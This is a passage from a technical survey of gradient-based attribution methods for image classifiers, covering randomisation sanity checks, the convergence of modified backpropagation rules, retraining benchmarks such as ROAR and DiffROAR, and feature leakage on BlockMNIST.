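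With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The rank correlation of the absolute scores with the original ones also stayed high, but the correlation with signs included dropped to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. Both methods multiply by the image, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image, especially if its background is zero. The bird therefore stayed visible even though the scores no longer matched the original ones.

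The result for guided backpropagation was partly wrong. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the code that had kept the method's maps identical even when the early layers were random. In an erratum published with the code, Adebayo and colleagues now say that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the weights of the later layers, but that randomising the early layers does distort its maps. They consider their overall findings unchanged, since the map from a fully random network still looks very like the input. But the criticism is now that guided backpropagation ignores the later part of the model, rather than all of it.

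The small network from the earlier sections, y = 4h1 − h2 + 5h3, shows how a rule can ignore part of the model. If we change the weight on h2 from −1 to −3, the output at the input (2, 1) falls from 1 to −5, and the raw gradient changes from (3, −5) to (1, −7). Guided backpropagation still gives (4, −4), because it blocks the negative signal to h2 whatever its size. LRP-z+ changes from (1, 0) to (−5, 0), so only its scale and sign change.

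### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained where the crisp pictures come from. They analysed an untrained network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. The raw gradient of such a network looks like noise, but they proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, regardless of which class is chosen.

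The proof relies on averaging. Each filter covers a small patch of the image and is on only if its weights have a positive dot product with the patch. The filters point in random directions, so when we average the ones that are on, their components perpendicular to the patch cancel and leave a copy of the patch, up to scale. For example, if the patch points along (1, 0) and the filter weights have a standard deviation of 1, the average of the filters that are on is about (0.8, 0).

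The raw gradient multiplies each of these filters by an output weight, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so the copies cancel. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so the copies add up. Choosing a different class only changes which filters contribute, and with many filters the average stays the same.

Small filters make the reconstruction easy. Nie and colleagues estimate that a layer of filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours needs at most about a thousand of them to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every hidden unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. Deconvnet returned noise from a random network without max-pooling. Adding max-pooling made the image recognisable, because the positions chosen by the pooling largely record which filters were on.

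The proof assumes random weights, so it doesn't directly apply to trained networks. For VGG-16, a classifier with 16 layers of weights, Nie and colleagues argue that the trained filters screen out some patches, such as those without edges, and that guided backpropagation reconstructs the rest. Their experiments support this. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the raw gradient's maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more than those of guided backpropagation or Deconvnet. When they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat, the raw gradient's map changed greatly, while the other two stayed almost the same. Guided backpropagation also gave almost the same map whether the fully connected layers at the top of VGG-16 had trained or random weights.

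### A product of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues showed that many other modified backward rules have a similar problem, including some unlike guided backpropagation. Their main theoretical result concerns the z+ rule of LRP, which the related methods Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation also use.

This rule counts only positive contributions. We can write the shares into which each unit divides its relevance as a matrix Z, in which the entry in row i and column j is the share of unit j's relevance that goes to unit i. If Z_1 is the matrix for the layer nearest the input and Z_n the one for the layer nearest the output, then

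R_input = Z_1·Z_2·…·Z_n·R_output

No share is negative, so the whole backward pass is a product of non-negative matrices.

Each column of Z_1 is the map that one unit in the first hidden layer would produce alone. Since these columns contain no negative numbers, they form a cone within the positive part of the space. Each column of Z_1·Z_2 is a combination of the columns of Z_1 with non-negative weights, so it lies inside that cone. Multiplying by Z_3 narrows the cone again in the same way. In the limit, the cone shrinks to a line, so every column of the product is a multiple of one vector, c, and the product has rank one.

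A toy example with two units in every layer shows how fast this can happen. Let the same matrix apply at each layer:

Z = [0.8 0.3; 0.2 0.7]

The first unit gives 80% of its relevance to the first unit below it and 20% to the second, while the second unit gives them 30% and 70%. Suppose the two top units represent classes A and B, and we explain each class in turn, starting with a relevance of 1.

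| Layers passed | Map for class A | Map for class B | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) | 53° |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.55) | 28° |
| 4 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.563, 0.438) | 7° |
| 8 | (0.602, 0.398) | (0.598, 0.402) | 0.4° |

After eight layers, the explanations for two different classes are practically the same. Both approach (0.6, 0.4), which depends on the layers below and not on the class.

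The algebra is short. A rank-one matrix has the form c·γᵀ, where γ is another fixed vector. If the product of the lower layers' matrices has this form and the upper layers deliver relevances v, the result is

(c·γᵀ)·v = (γᵀv)·c

Because γᵀv is a single number, the upper layers, including the final layer that distinguishes classes, can affect only the scale and sign of the map. Researchers normally rescale maps before displaying them, which removes the difference in scale.

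The theorem applies only to an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, and the limit must not have a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if the corresponding units send their relevance to entirely different places. If each unit in the toy example sent all its relevance to the unit directly below, the two maps would stay 90° apart at every layer.

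Fully connected layers mix relevance thoroughly enough to meet the conditions. Convolutions mix it more slowly, because units at distant positions share no inputs. Relevance first aligns across channels at each position, and the overlap between neighbouring filters then spreads the alignment across the image.

The theorem establishes a tendency, but not how far it goes in a real network, which has a finite number of layers. Sixt and colleagues simulated this with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16 and found that after seven multiplications the columns of the product were identical to within the computer's rounding error. The raw gradient and LRP-z are also products of matrices, but those matrices have entries of both signs, so the columns of the product are not confined to a shrinking cone.

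### Tests on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on a small six-layer network, VGG-16, and the deeper ResNet-50, whose skip connections carry activations past some of its layers. They used 200 validation images.

One test left the trained network unchanged and compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a picture of a cat and a dog, LRP-z+ on VGG-16 gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

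Randomising the weights from the top down split the methods in the same way. The converging methods still produced similar maps after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. For some of the LRP variants, randomising the last layer reversed the sign of the map, as changing one weight did in the small network. The reported similarity is therefore the higher of the values calculated with and without inverting the map.

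They also devised a more direct measure, *cosine similarity convergence*. It keeps the trained weights and replaces the relevances at an upper layer with two random vectors. The method's own rule passes both down through the network, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how closely they align at each layer. A cosine of 1 means that they now differ only in scale. At convolutional layers, the measure compares the vectors position by position, so it shows whether the channels have aligned at each position, even if the amount of relevance still varies across the image.

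With five random vectors for each of the 200 images, every modified method except LRP-z and DeepLIFT reached a cosine of at least 0.99. The median for LRP-z+ exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The LRP variant that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1 also converged. Raising the weights to 5 and 4 reduced the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier. The negative relevance that distinguishes the classes also seems to bring back the noise, which is a problem for anyone who chose LRP for its clean maps.

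The theorem does not cover all of the methods that failed. Guided backpropagation applies a ReLU to the gradient signal during the backward pass, so that pass isn't a fixed product of matrices, and Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory. Their explanation for PatternAttribution, which multiplies the weights by estimates of the signal in the data, relies partly on measurements of a single set of trained patterns.

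They suggest that few people noticed the problem because standard test images contain one object, so a map that is the same for every class still highlights the right object. They also accept that the problem may be harmless in some uses. For example, when a network detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, local low-level features may be enough to predict the disease, and the scan contains no competing object.

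### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT changes the backward rule and separates positive from negative relevance, but it avoids convergence because the two mix at every linear layer. Relevance that passes through a negative weight changes sign, so evidence against a class can still influence the final map.

Sixt and colleagues confirmed this by removing the mixing. They passed positive relevance only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones, and the altered method converged as the theory predicted. This is their best evidence about the cause, because changing a single step of the method produced the failure.

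Other repairs work only in part. One popular recipe uses LRP-z in the fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, the resulting maps changed when the weights were random. But the relevances began to converge as soon as they entered the convolutional layers, so the upper layers could change the brightness of whole areas of the map but not which details appeared within them. The recipe did not prevent convergence on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Its last convolutional layers work on a grid of 7 × 7 positions, small enough for a few overlapping filters to mix relevance across the whole image.

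Contrastive LRP makes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, and subtracts the second from the first. In the toy example, subtracting B's map from A's after eight layers leaves (0.004, −0.004), less than 1% of either map. Rescaling makes this difference visible, but the difference would point along the same line for any two classes. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation instead uses negative weights at the final layer. This makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but Sixt and colleagues argue that the sensitivity would disappear in a network with more fully connected layers.

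### Objections to randomisation tests

Critics have questioned whether a map should always change when the weights do. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task can confound the result. If a picture contains only a digit, a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but the map for a random network may also highlight it merely because the network responds to the image. The maps would then be similar because of the pictures, even if the method had no fault.

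They designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should look different from the map for a random one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which were incomplete. In another, each image paired a photograph from one group of classes with a photograph from another group, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation did as well as the raw gradient. Both methods highlighted the espresso when the network had learned the task, and the espresso and the baboon when the network was random.

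Yona and Greenfeld's result shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, which is consistent with the corrected results of Adebayo and colleagues. It doesn't show that guided backpropagation depends on the later layers, because they compared networks with different training, which can differ in their early filters as well as their late ones. The random-class tests compare two outputs of the same network, which share every weight below the last layer, and guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for both.

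Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) made a broader case in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped to introduce LRP, one of the criticized methods. They first showed that two kinds of test conflict. Guided backpropagation does worse than the raw gradient when the weights are random, but it did substantially better when they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. On this test of output faithfulness, which used 1,000 ImageNet images, several LRP variants also beat the raw gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

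Binder and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to SSIM. One factor in its formula is the covariance between the two maps, which is close to zero when the maps are unrelated noise. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score for sensitivity to the weights. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their low similarity after randomisation may be partly due to that noise as well as to the change in weights.

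They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure. Cascading randomisation starts at the top, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, and a correct map should ignore it both before and after randomisation. They proved that units with large activations are likely to keep contributing heavily after the layers above them are randomised. Skip connections preserve even more structure. In ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, randomising a single layer left the logits strongly correlated with their original values, so an explanation of those logits should not change much.

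These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect. The test is still commonly used this way. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and compares the maps using correlations.

Most of what Sixt and colleagues found does not depend on randomising weights. The rank-one theorem is a mathematical result, and cosine similarity convergence uses neither random weights nor SSIM. Their random-class test does use SSIM, so noise may have lowered the scores of the methods that passed, but it can't explain why the others scored close to 1. Shared lower layers would make the maps for two classes somewhat alike, but not practically identical. Binder and colleagues do weaken the comparison of maps before and after randomising the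 weights, especially as a way to rank the methods that passed.

The good results with blurred patches are compatible with this. When an image has one main object, a map that outlines it will pick out patches that matter to the prediction, even if the map would have outlined the same object for any other class. Guided backpropagation can therefore score well on output faithfulness while leaving out the layers that distinguished between the classes.

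### Regions that cannot affect the output

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) built a test in which some scores are certainly wrong, without using random weights or altered images. An earlier test had placed four images in a 2 × 2 grid and measured how much of the positive score for a class fell on the image of that class. But a network that sees the whole grid may use evidence from the other images. For example, if two images show dogs of different breeds, one dog's features can raise the network's output for the other breed.

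Their version, DiFull, cuts those connections. It passes each image through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own copy of the final classifier. The output for the top-left image can't depend on the other three, so any score they receive for it is an error. Rao and colleagues put an image of the same class as the top-left one in the bottom-right corner, to identify methods that highlight everything resembling the class even when the output doesn't depend on it.

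Grad-CAM highlighted both images of the repeated class, although only the top-left one could affect the output. This happened because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over positions to give each feature map a single weight, as in the earlier example with two positions. A feature that matters in the top-left image therefore also gets a score in the bottom-right one. Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM also give each feature map a single weight, and they had the same problem. Layer-CAM, which does not average the gradients over positions, avoided this problem.

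RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, also assigned importance to the disconnected images, because a pixel that shares a mask with an important pixel gets part of that pixel's score. Covering one patch at a time worked well, since covering a disconnected image does not change the output.

The raw gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation scored nearly perfectly, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero and guided backpropagation has no signal to pass back along a missing connection. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, repeated the test on deeper networks and added LRP, mainly in a version that applies the z+ rule to most of the convolutional layers. LRP also scored nearly perfectly, but they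 point out that it lacks implementation invariance, so it could assign relevance to the disconnected images in an equivalent network built differently.

DiFull does not test whether the scores inside the permitted image are right, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Guided backpropagation can therefore pass because its map stays within the top-left image, even if that map is much the same for every class. Grad-CAM, by contrast, responds to changes in the weights but fails DiFull because it gives scores to images that the output cannot depend on.

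These failures have specific causes, so we can predict which other methods will share them. Discarding negative signals at every layer removes the influence of the later layers, and averaging derivatives over positions assigns credit to positions where the derivative is zero. DeepLIFT changes the backward rule but keeps negative relevance, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad do not change the backward rule, so none of the three loses the influence of the later layers in this way. The results are strong evidence that guided backpropagation and the z+ rule do not explain why a network chose one class over another, but they are not evidence against modifying gradients in general.

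## 2020–2021: Raw gradients fail tests of their own

The raw gradient did well in the randomisation tests and in DiFull, but those tests check only that a map depends on the weights and assigns nothing to disconnected pixels. In 2020 and 2021, two papers examined whether the gradient shows what a classifier bases its decisions on, and both concluded that for ordinary networks it often doesn't. A bad result can mean that the gradient misrepresents the model, or that it accurately represents a model that responds to things people don't expect.

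### The same probabilities with different gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, started from a property of softmax. Suppose we add the same function g(x) to every logit f_i. This multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by exp(g), which cancels and leaves the probability p_i of class i as it was:

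exp(f_i + g) / Σ_j exp(f_j + g) = exp(g)·exp(f_i) / (exp(g)·Σ_j exp(f_j)) = p_i

The probabilities, the predicted class and the training loss all stay the same at every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g, and g can be any function.

For example, take a classifier with two classes whose logits are simply x1 and x2, and let g = 10·x2.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
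| Logits | x1 and x2 | x1 + 10·x2 and 11·x2 |
| Probabilities at (2, 1) | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Gradient of the first logit | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| Gradient of the first logit minus the second | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient of log p_1 at (2, 1) | (0.27, −0.27) | (0.27, −0.27) |

The first logit's gradient makes x2 look irrelevant to class 1 before the change and ten times as important as x1 after it. Both results misrepresent the classification, because raising x2 makes class 1 less likely in either version. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a logit's gradient is meaningless on its own. The problem affects any method that explains a single logit, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. With a baseline of zero, the Integrated Gradients scores for the first logit at (2, 1) would change from (2, 0) to (2, 10).

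This also qualifies the claim that raw gradients satisfy implementation invariance. The gradient of a logit satisfies this axiom if two models count as equivalent only when their logits are equal, but violates it if equal probabilities are enough.

The obvious reply is to explain an output that depends only on differences between logits. The gradient of a logit difference is immune to the shift because g cancels in the subtraction, and so is the gradient of a log-probability, which works out as

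∇log p_i = Σ_j p_j·(∇f_i − ∇f_j)

This is an average of comparisons between class i and every class, weighted toward the most likely rivals. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) makes the same point about the gradient of the probability itself, which differs only by a factor of p_i. So the shift shows that a gradient taken from the wrong output can misrepresent a classification, even though the gradient of the first logit accurately described that logit throughout.

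The reply has drawbacks. The gradient of a log-probability, like that of a probability, shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can then dominate it. The gradient of a logit difference doesn't shrink in this way, but someone has to choose which class to compare against.

They also show that gradients of the loss can differ widely when the loss values barely do. Their example adds a fast, shallow wave, ε·sin(m·x), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative changes by up to 10, and a faster wave would change it by more. The new derivative is correct, but it holds only over a tiny distance, since the wave's slope reverses about every 0.0003. The example proves that such differences are possible, not that trained networks contain such waves. In general, one can change a network's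 gradient maps without changing its predictions.

### The classifier as a model of the data

If gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that the gradients of real classifiers have any visible relation to the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that a classifier also implicitly models what the images in each class look like. They define a joint density for images and classes,

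p(x, y = i) = exp(f_i(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the softmax probabilities, so the definition is consistent with the classifier. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of f_i is also the gradient of log p(x | y = i). It then points in the direction that makes the image more typical of class i.

On this view, adding the function g changes how common each image is under the implicit model, but not which class the image probably belongs to. The usual classification loss does not constrain that frequency. The hypothesis is that gradients look sensible when the implicit density happens to be close to the real distribution of images.

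Srinivas and Fleuret tested this by making the density better or worse on purpose. They trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. To improve the density they used score matching, which pushes the gradient of the model's log-density towards that of the data. Nobody knows the data's true density, but integration by parts turns the objective into one that needs only the model:

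the average over the data of (the sum of the second derivatives of f_i + ½·‖∇f_i‖²)

Making this small puts real images near peaks of the density, where the slope is small and the surface curves downwards. Calculating second derivatives for every pixel takes a lot of computing power, so they estimated the sum by comparing the logit for an image with the logits for noisy copies of it. To make the density worse, they used "anti-score-matching", which rewards upward curvature up to a limit. Another version of the network had only a penalty on the gradient's size.

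To check the densities, they started from random inputs and followed each network's gradient to generate images of a given class. They then tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognise the class.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.60% | 80.07% |

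None of the generated images looked realistic. Other settings for score matching reduced accuracy less, and one reached 75.37% and 85.64% on the two measures.

They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy each network kept. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best and the anti-score-matched network did worst, as the hypothesis predicts. But the two best networks might just tolerate damaged images better. To rule this out, Srinivas and Fleuret used each of the four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to replace, but measured accuracy on the same ordinary network every time. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

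This result supports the view that the gradient gives a misleading picture of the model, at least of how the model reacts to large changes. It also shows the weakness of the test, since a map can score well by highlighting the parts of a photograph that usually matter, even if it doesn't describe the particular network at all.

The experiments are less clear about the density hypothesis itself. Score matching includes a penalty on gradient size, and a network trained with the penalty alone produced more recognisable images than the main score-matched network did. Smoothness could therefore explain much of the improvement. The ordinary network also gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so it was not a good model of the data. Srinivas and Fleuret don't explain why ordinary training should bring the two distributions closer together. They advise avoiding logit gradients for interpretation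 or, failing that, using them only with score-matched or gradient-penalised networks.

Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, later gave an explanation based on which changes a network responds to. Realistic images fill only a thin surface, the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. They showed that if a network responds less to changes that leave this surface than to changes along it, its gradient lies roughly along the surface and therefore looks like a natural change to the image. They confirmed the pattern in networks trained with gradient penalties, random noise or adversarial examples. If they are right, an ordinary network's messy gradient may accurately reflect the network's response to unnatural changes.

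### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that deletion tests, which replace a map's top-ranked pixels, can be badly misleading. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the images, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

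Their solution, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), builds the retraining into the test. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image using the original network's maps, replaces the highest-ranked share, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the ranking. With 90% of the pixels removed on ImageNet, the results were:

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
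|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Raw gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09% |

Removing the pixels that the raw gradient ranked highest did less damage than removing pixels at random. Only one method in the table beat random removal. It squares the gradient for each noisy copy of the image, then averages the results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that this method tended to remove whole objects, while the less successful methods removed pixels scattered across the image. A network can often predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, so the test probably favours methods whose high scores are clustered together.

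### The sign issue

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that the poor results come partly from how ROAR treats negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first and those with strongly negative scores last. But a strongly negative feature is usually informative, because it is evidence for another class.

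The removal can even make such a feature more informative. Suppose a curved stroke appears in 40 of 100 images of class A and 90 of 100 images of class B, and a map scores it as evidence for B. The stroke gets negative scores in the images of A and positive scores in the images of B, so ROAR deletes it from B and leaves it in A. An image with the stroke had a 31% chance of belonging to A before the deletion and has a 100% chance afterwards, so the new network can learn to recognise A by the stroke alone. Cai and colleagues call this the *sign issue*, and prove that features shared between classes in this way become more informative after the removal.

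They add that even evidence for a class can get a negative score if the method explains the softmax probability. For example, a feature that raises one class's logit by 1 and the only other class's logit by 2 makes the first class less probable. A negative score on part of the object is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

Their experiments show how much the results depend on whether the test removes or keeps the top-ranked pixels. The 2025 extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* gives the accuracies for a small network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. When the test removed the top-ranked 90% of pixels, retrained accuracy was 78.62% for a random ranking, 88.93% for the raw gradient and 97.02% for Integrated Gradients, making Integrated Gradients the worst of the three. When the test kept only the top-ranked 10%, the accuracies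 were 78.62%, 94.38% and 98.99%, making Integrated Gradients the best.

Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet figures support the same conclusion. Networks trained on only the 10% of pixels with the highest raw gradients reached 67.63% accuracy, and those trained on only the lowest 10% reached 66.75%, while a random 10% gave about 63.6%. Both sets beat the random one because the lowest gradients are strongly negative, not close to zero. When they squared the gradients, which removes the sign, the raw gradient did slightly better than random. So their "worse than random" result comes more from treating negative gradients as unimportant than from the gradients themselves.

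Even after correction for the sign, the raw gradient still performs poorly. Cai and colleagues prefer a test that retrains only the last layer of the original network, which keeps it closer to the model being explained. They measured accuracy while keeping the pixels with the highest scores, and again while removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. The area between the two accuracy curves, shown below, would be zero for a random ranking.

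| Network and data | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| Swin-T (a transformer), ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

Except on MNIST, the raw gradient scores close to zero or below. But the comparison with Integrated Gradients isn't neutral. The tests blank out pixels with the same baseline value that Integrated Gradients uses, and Cai and colleagues judge the tests partly by whether Integrated Gradients wins, as they expected from theory. When Integrated Gradients did badly on Swin-T, they looked for a fault in the method, such as opposing effects that cancel along the path, rather than in the test. The raw gradient may still measure sensitivity correctly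 even if it poorly predicts the effect of blanking out pixels.

Retraining tests therefore measure how much useful information is left in the data after someone edits it using the maps. They don't directly test whether the maps describe a particular network, so we can't tell from a low score whether the maps misdescribe the network or only fail to identify the useful information in the data.

### Large gradients against small ones

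In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the more precise assumption that inputs with larger gradients matter more to a prediction. They ranked pixels by the size of the gradient and ignored its sign, so the sign issue doesn't undermine their main results.

Their score, DiffROAR, compares two retrained networks:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

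A random ranking scores zero on average. If the top 10% of pixels gave 60% accuracy and the bottom 10% gave 65%, the score would be −5 points, and the pixels with the smallest gradients would be more useful than those with the largest.

Shah and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training repeatedly finds the small change to each image, within a fixed size limit, that most increases the loss, and trains the network on the changed image. The networks for the first two datasets below were fully connected with two hidden layers, and the rest were ResNets.

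| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | positive for all k below 100% | positive, and 10–30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | no better than random for most k | positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | negative for k below 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes) | negative for k below 40% | positive |

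Allowing larger adversarial changes during training raised the scores on all four datasets. The contrast between ordinary and adversarial training was similar for three other architectures. With k at 20%, their scores were about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

Shah and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 tests with gradients of the loss, and the ordinary networks still scored below zero for k under 30%. Srinivas and Fleuret's shift doesn't change the loss, so the choice of a single logit can't have caused the failure.

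These benchmarks alone don't show whether gradients misrepresent the model. DiffROAR measures how useful the pixels are to a new network, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the new network learns the same features as the original. If the original network ignores some informative pixels, a correct map would give those pixels small gradients and would score worse on DiffROAR as a result. The success of adversarial training makes this explanation for low scores more likely, because the gradients were computed the same way for both kinds of network.

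### BlockMNIST

To find out what the gradient gets wrong, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the evidence for the class was in each image. Each image consists of two blocks of equal size, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the class. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

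Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients highlighted both blocks in the ordinary networks and only the digit in the adversarially trained ones.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient was highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, which they call *feature leakage*. They tested this with BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top. Ordinary networks trained on these images had gradients that highlighted only the digit. But what the networks responded to had changed along with the gradient. They no longer responded to digits elsewhere, since their accuracy fell to about 55% when the digit was at the bottom.

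Other attribution methods also show leakage. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and LRP all highlighted the uninformative block on BlockMNIST, and for the ResNet, LRP sometimes highlighted only that block. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, also highlighted the uninformative block. It uses no derivatives, so its result suggests that the network's output does respond to changes in that block, even if they rarely change the predicted class.

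On BlockMNIST, the gradient is therefore wrong as a list of the evidence behind the prediction, because the network would have given the same answer without the highlighted block. It still seems to be right as a measure of sensitivity, because a digit might have appeared in that block. Shah and colleagues accept that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but point out that a user would probably conclude that the uninformative pattern had mattered to the prediction.

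### A theorem for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the problem. Each input consists of d blocks, and one of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains a signal whose sign gives the class. The other blocks, including the entire second half, contain only slight noise. The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLUs. By an earlier result, if training such a network converges, it converges to a classifier that maximizes the smallest margin by which it classifies any example in the data correctly.

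According to the theorem, some classifier of this kind has a gradient that is equally large in all of the first d/2 blocks and zero in the rest. The zeros correctly mark the positions that never matter, but the gradient doesn't show which of the first d/2 blocks contains the signal. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training always finds such a classifier, but an ordinary trained network behaved the same way in an experiment with ten inputs and 10,000 hidden units.

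The classifier in the proof is simple enough to write out. With ten inputs and no noise, one of x1 to x5 is 1 or −1 and everything else is 0. Apart from a constant factor, the classifier is

F = ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s), where s = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

For an input with x2 = 1, the sum s is 1 and F is 2. Raising any of the first five inputs by 0.1 raises F to 2.1, so their derivatives are equal. This input lies on a border between linear regions, but the five slopes equal one another on each side of it. The gradient accurately describes a network that adds up five positions regardless of which one holds the signal. Here the theorem clearly supports the second reading.

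Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a different network for the same data, which apart from a constant factor is

G = Σ_i [ReLU(3·x_i − 1) − ReLU(−3·x_i − 1)], for i from 1 to 5

For the same input, only the first ReLU for x2 is on, so G is also 2. F and G agree on every input in the noiseless dataset. But the gradient of G is 3 for x2 and 0 for everything else, because a small change to an empty position does not turn on its unit. Shah and colleagues could not prove the conjecture, but their adversarially trained network also highlighted only the input with the signal.

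The two gradients differ because F and G respond differently to changes in their inputs. If we lower all five inputs by 0.3, F falls from 2 to −1 and gives the wrong class, while G falls only to 1.1. A map for F that highlighted x2 alone would hide this weakness.

Gradient times input singles out x2 in both networks, but only because the empty positions are exactly zero. In BlockMNIST the other block contains a pattern of lines, so multiplying by the input would not remove that block from the attribution.

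## 2022–2025: The case for leaving the gradient alone

The tests of 2020 and 2021 showed that the raw gradient often fails to identify the evidence behind a prediction, although it still seemed to measure sensitivity correctly. The gradient's defenders argue that no other scores describe a model's response to small changes as accurately, and that methods which clean up the gradient describe a different model.

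### The best local approximation

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, tried to define faithfulness precisely enough to prove which methods have it. They consider differentiable classifiers with continuous inputs. Their weaker requirement is that if a feature has a positive score, a slight increase in it must raise the output and a slight decrease must lower it, with the reverse for a negative score. The gradient always meets this requirement, and no method that meets it can give a feature a score with the opposite sign to the gradient's.

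The stronger requirement concerns sizes. Suppose a method gives scores s at the input x, and we change the inputs by a small vector h. If we multiply each change by its score and add up the results, we get a predicted change in the output, h·s. The error of this prediction is

e(h) = C(x + h) − C(x) − h·s

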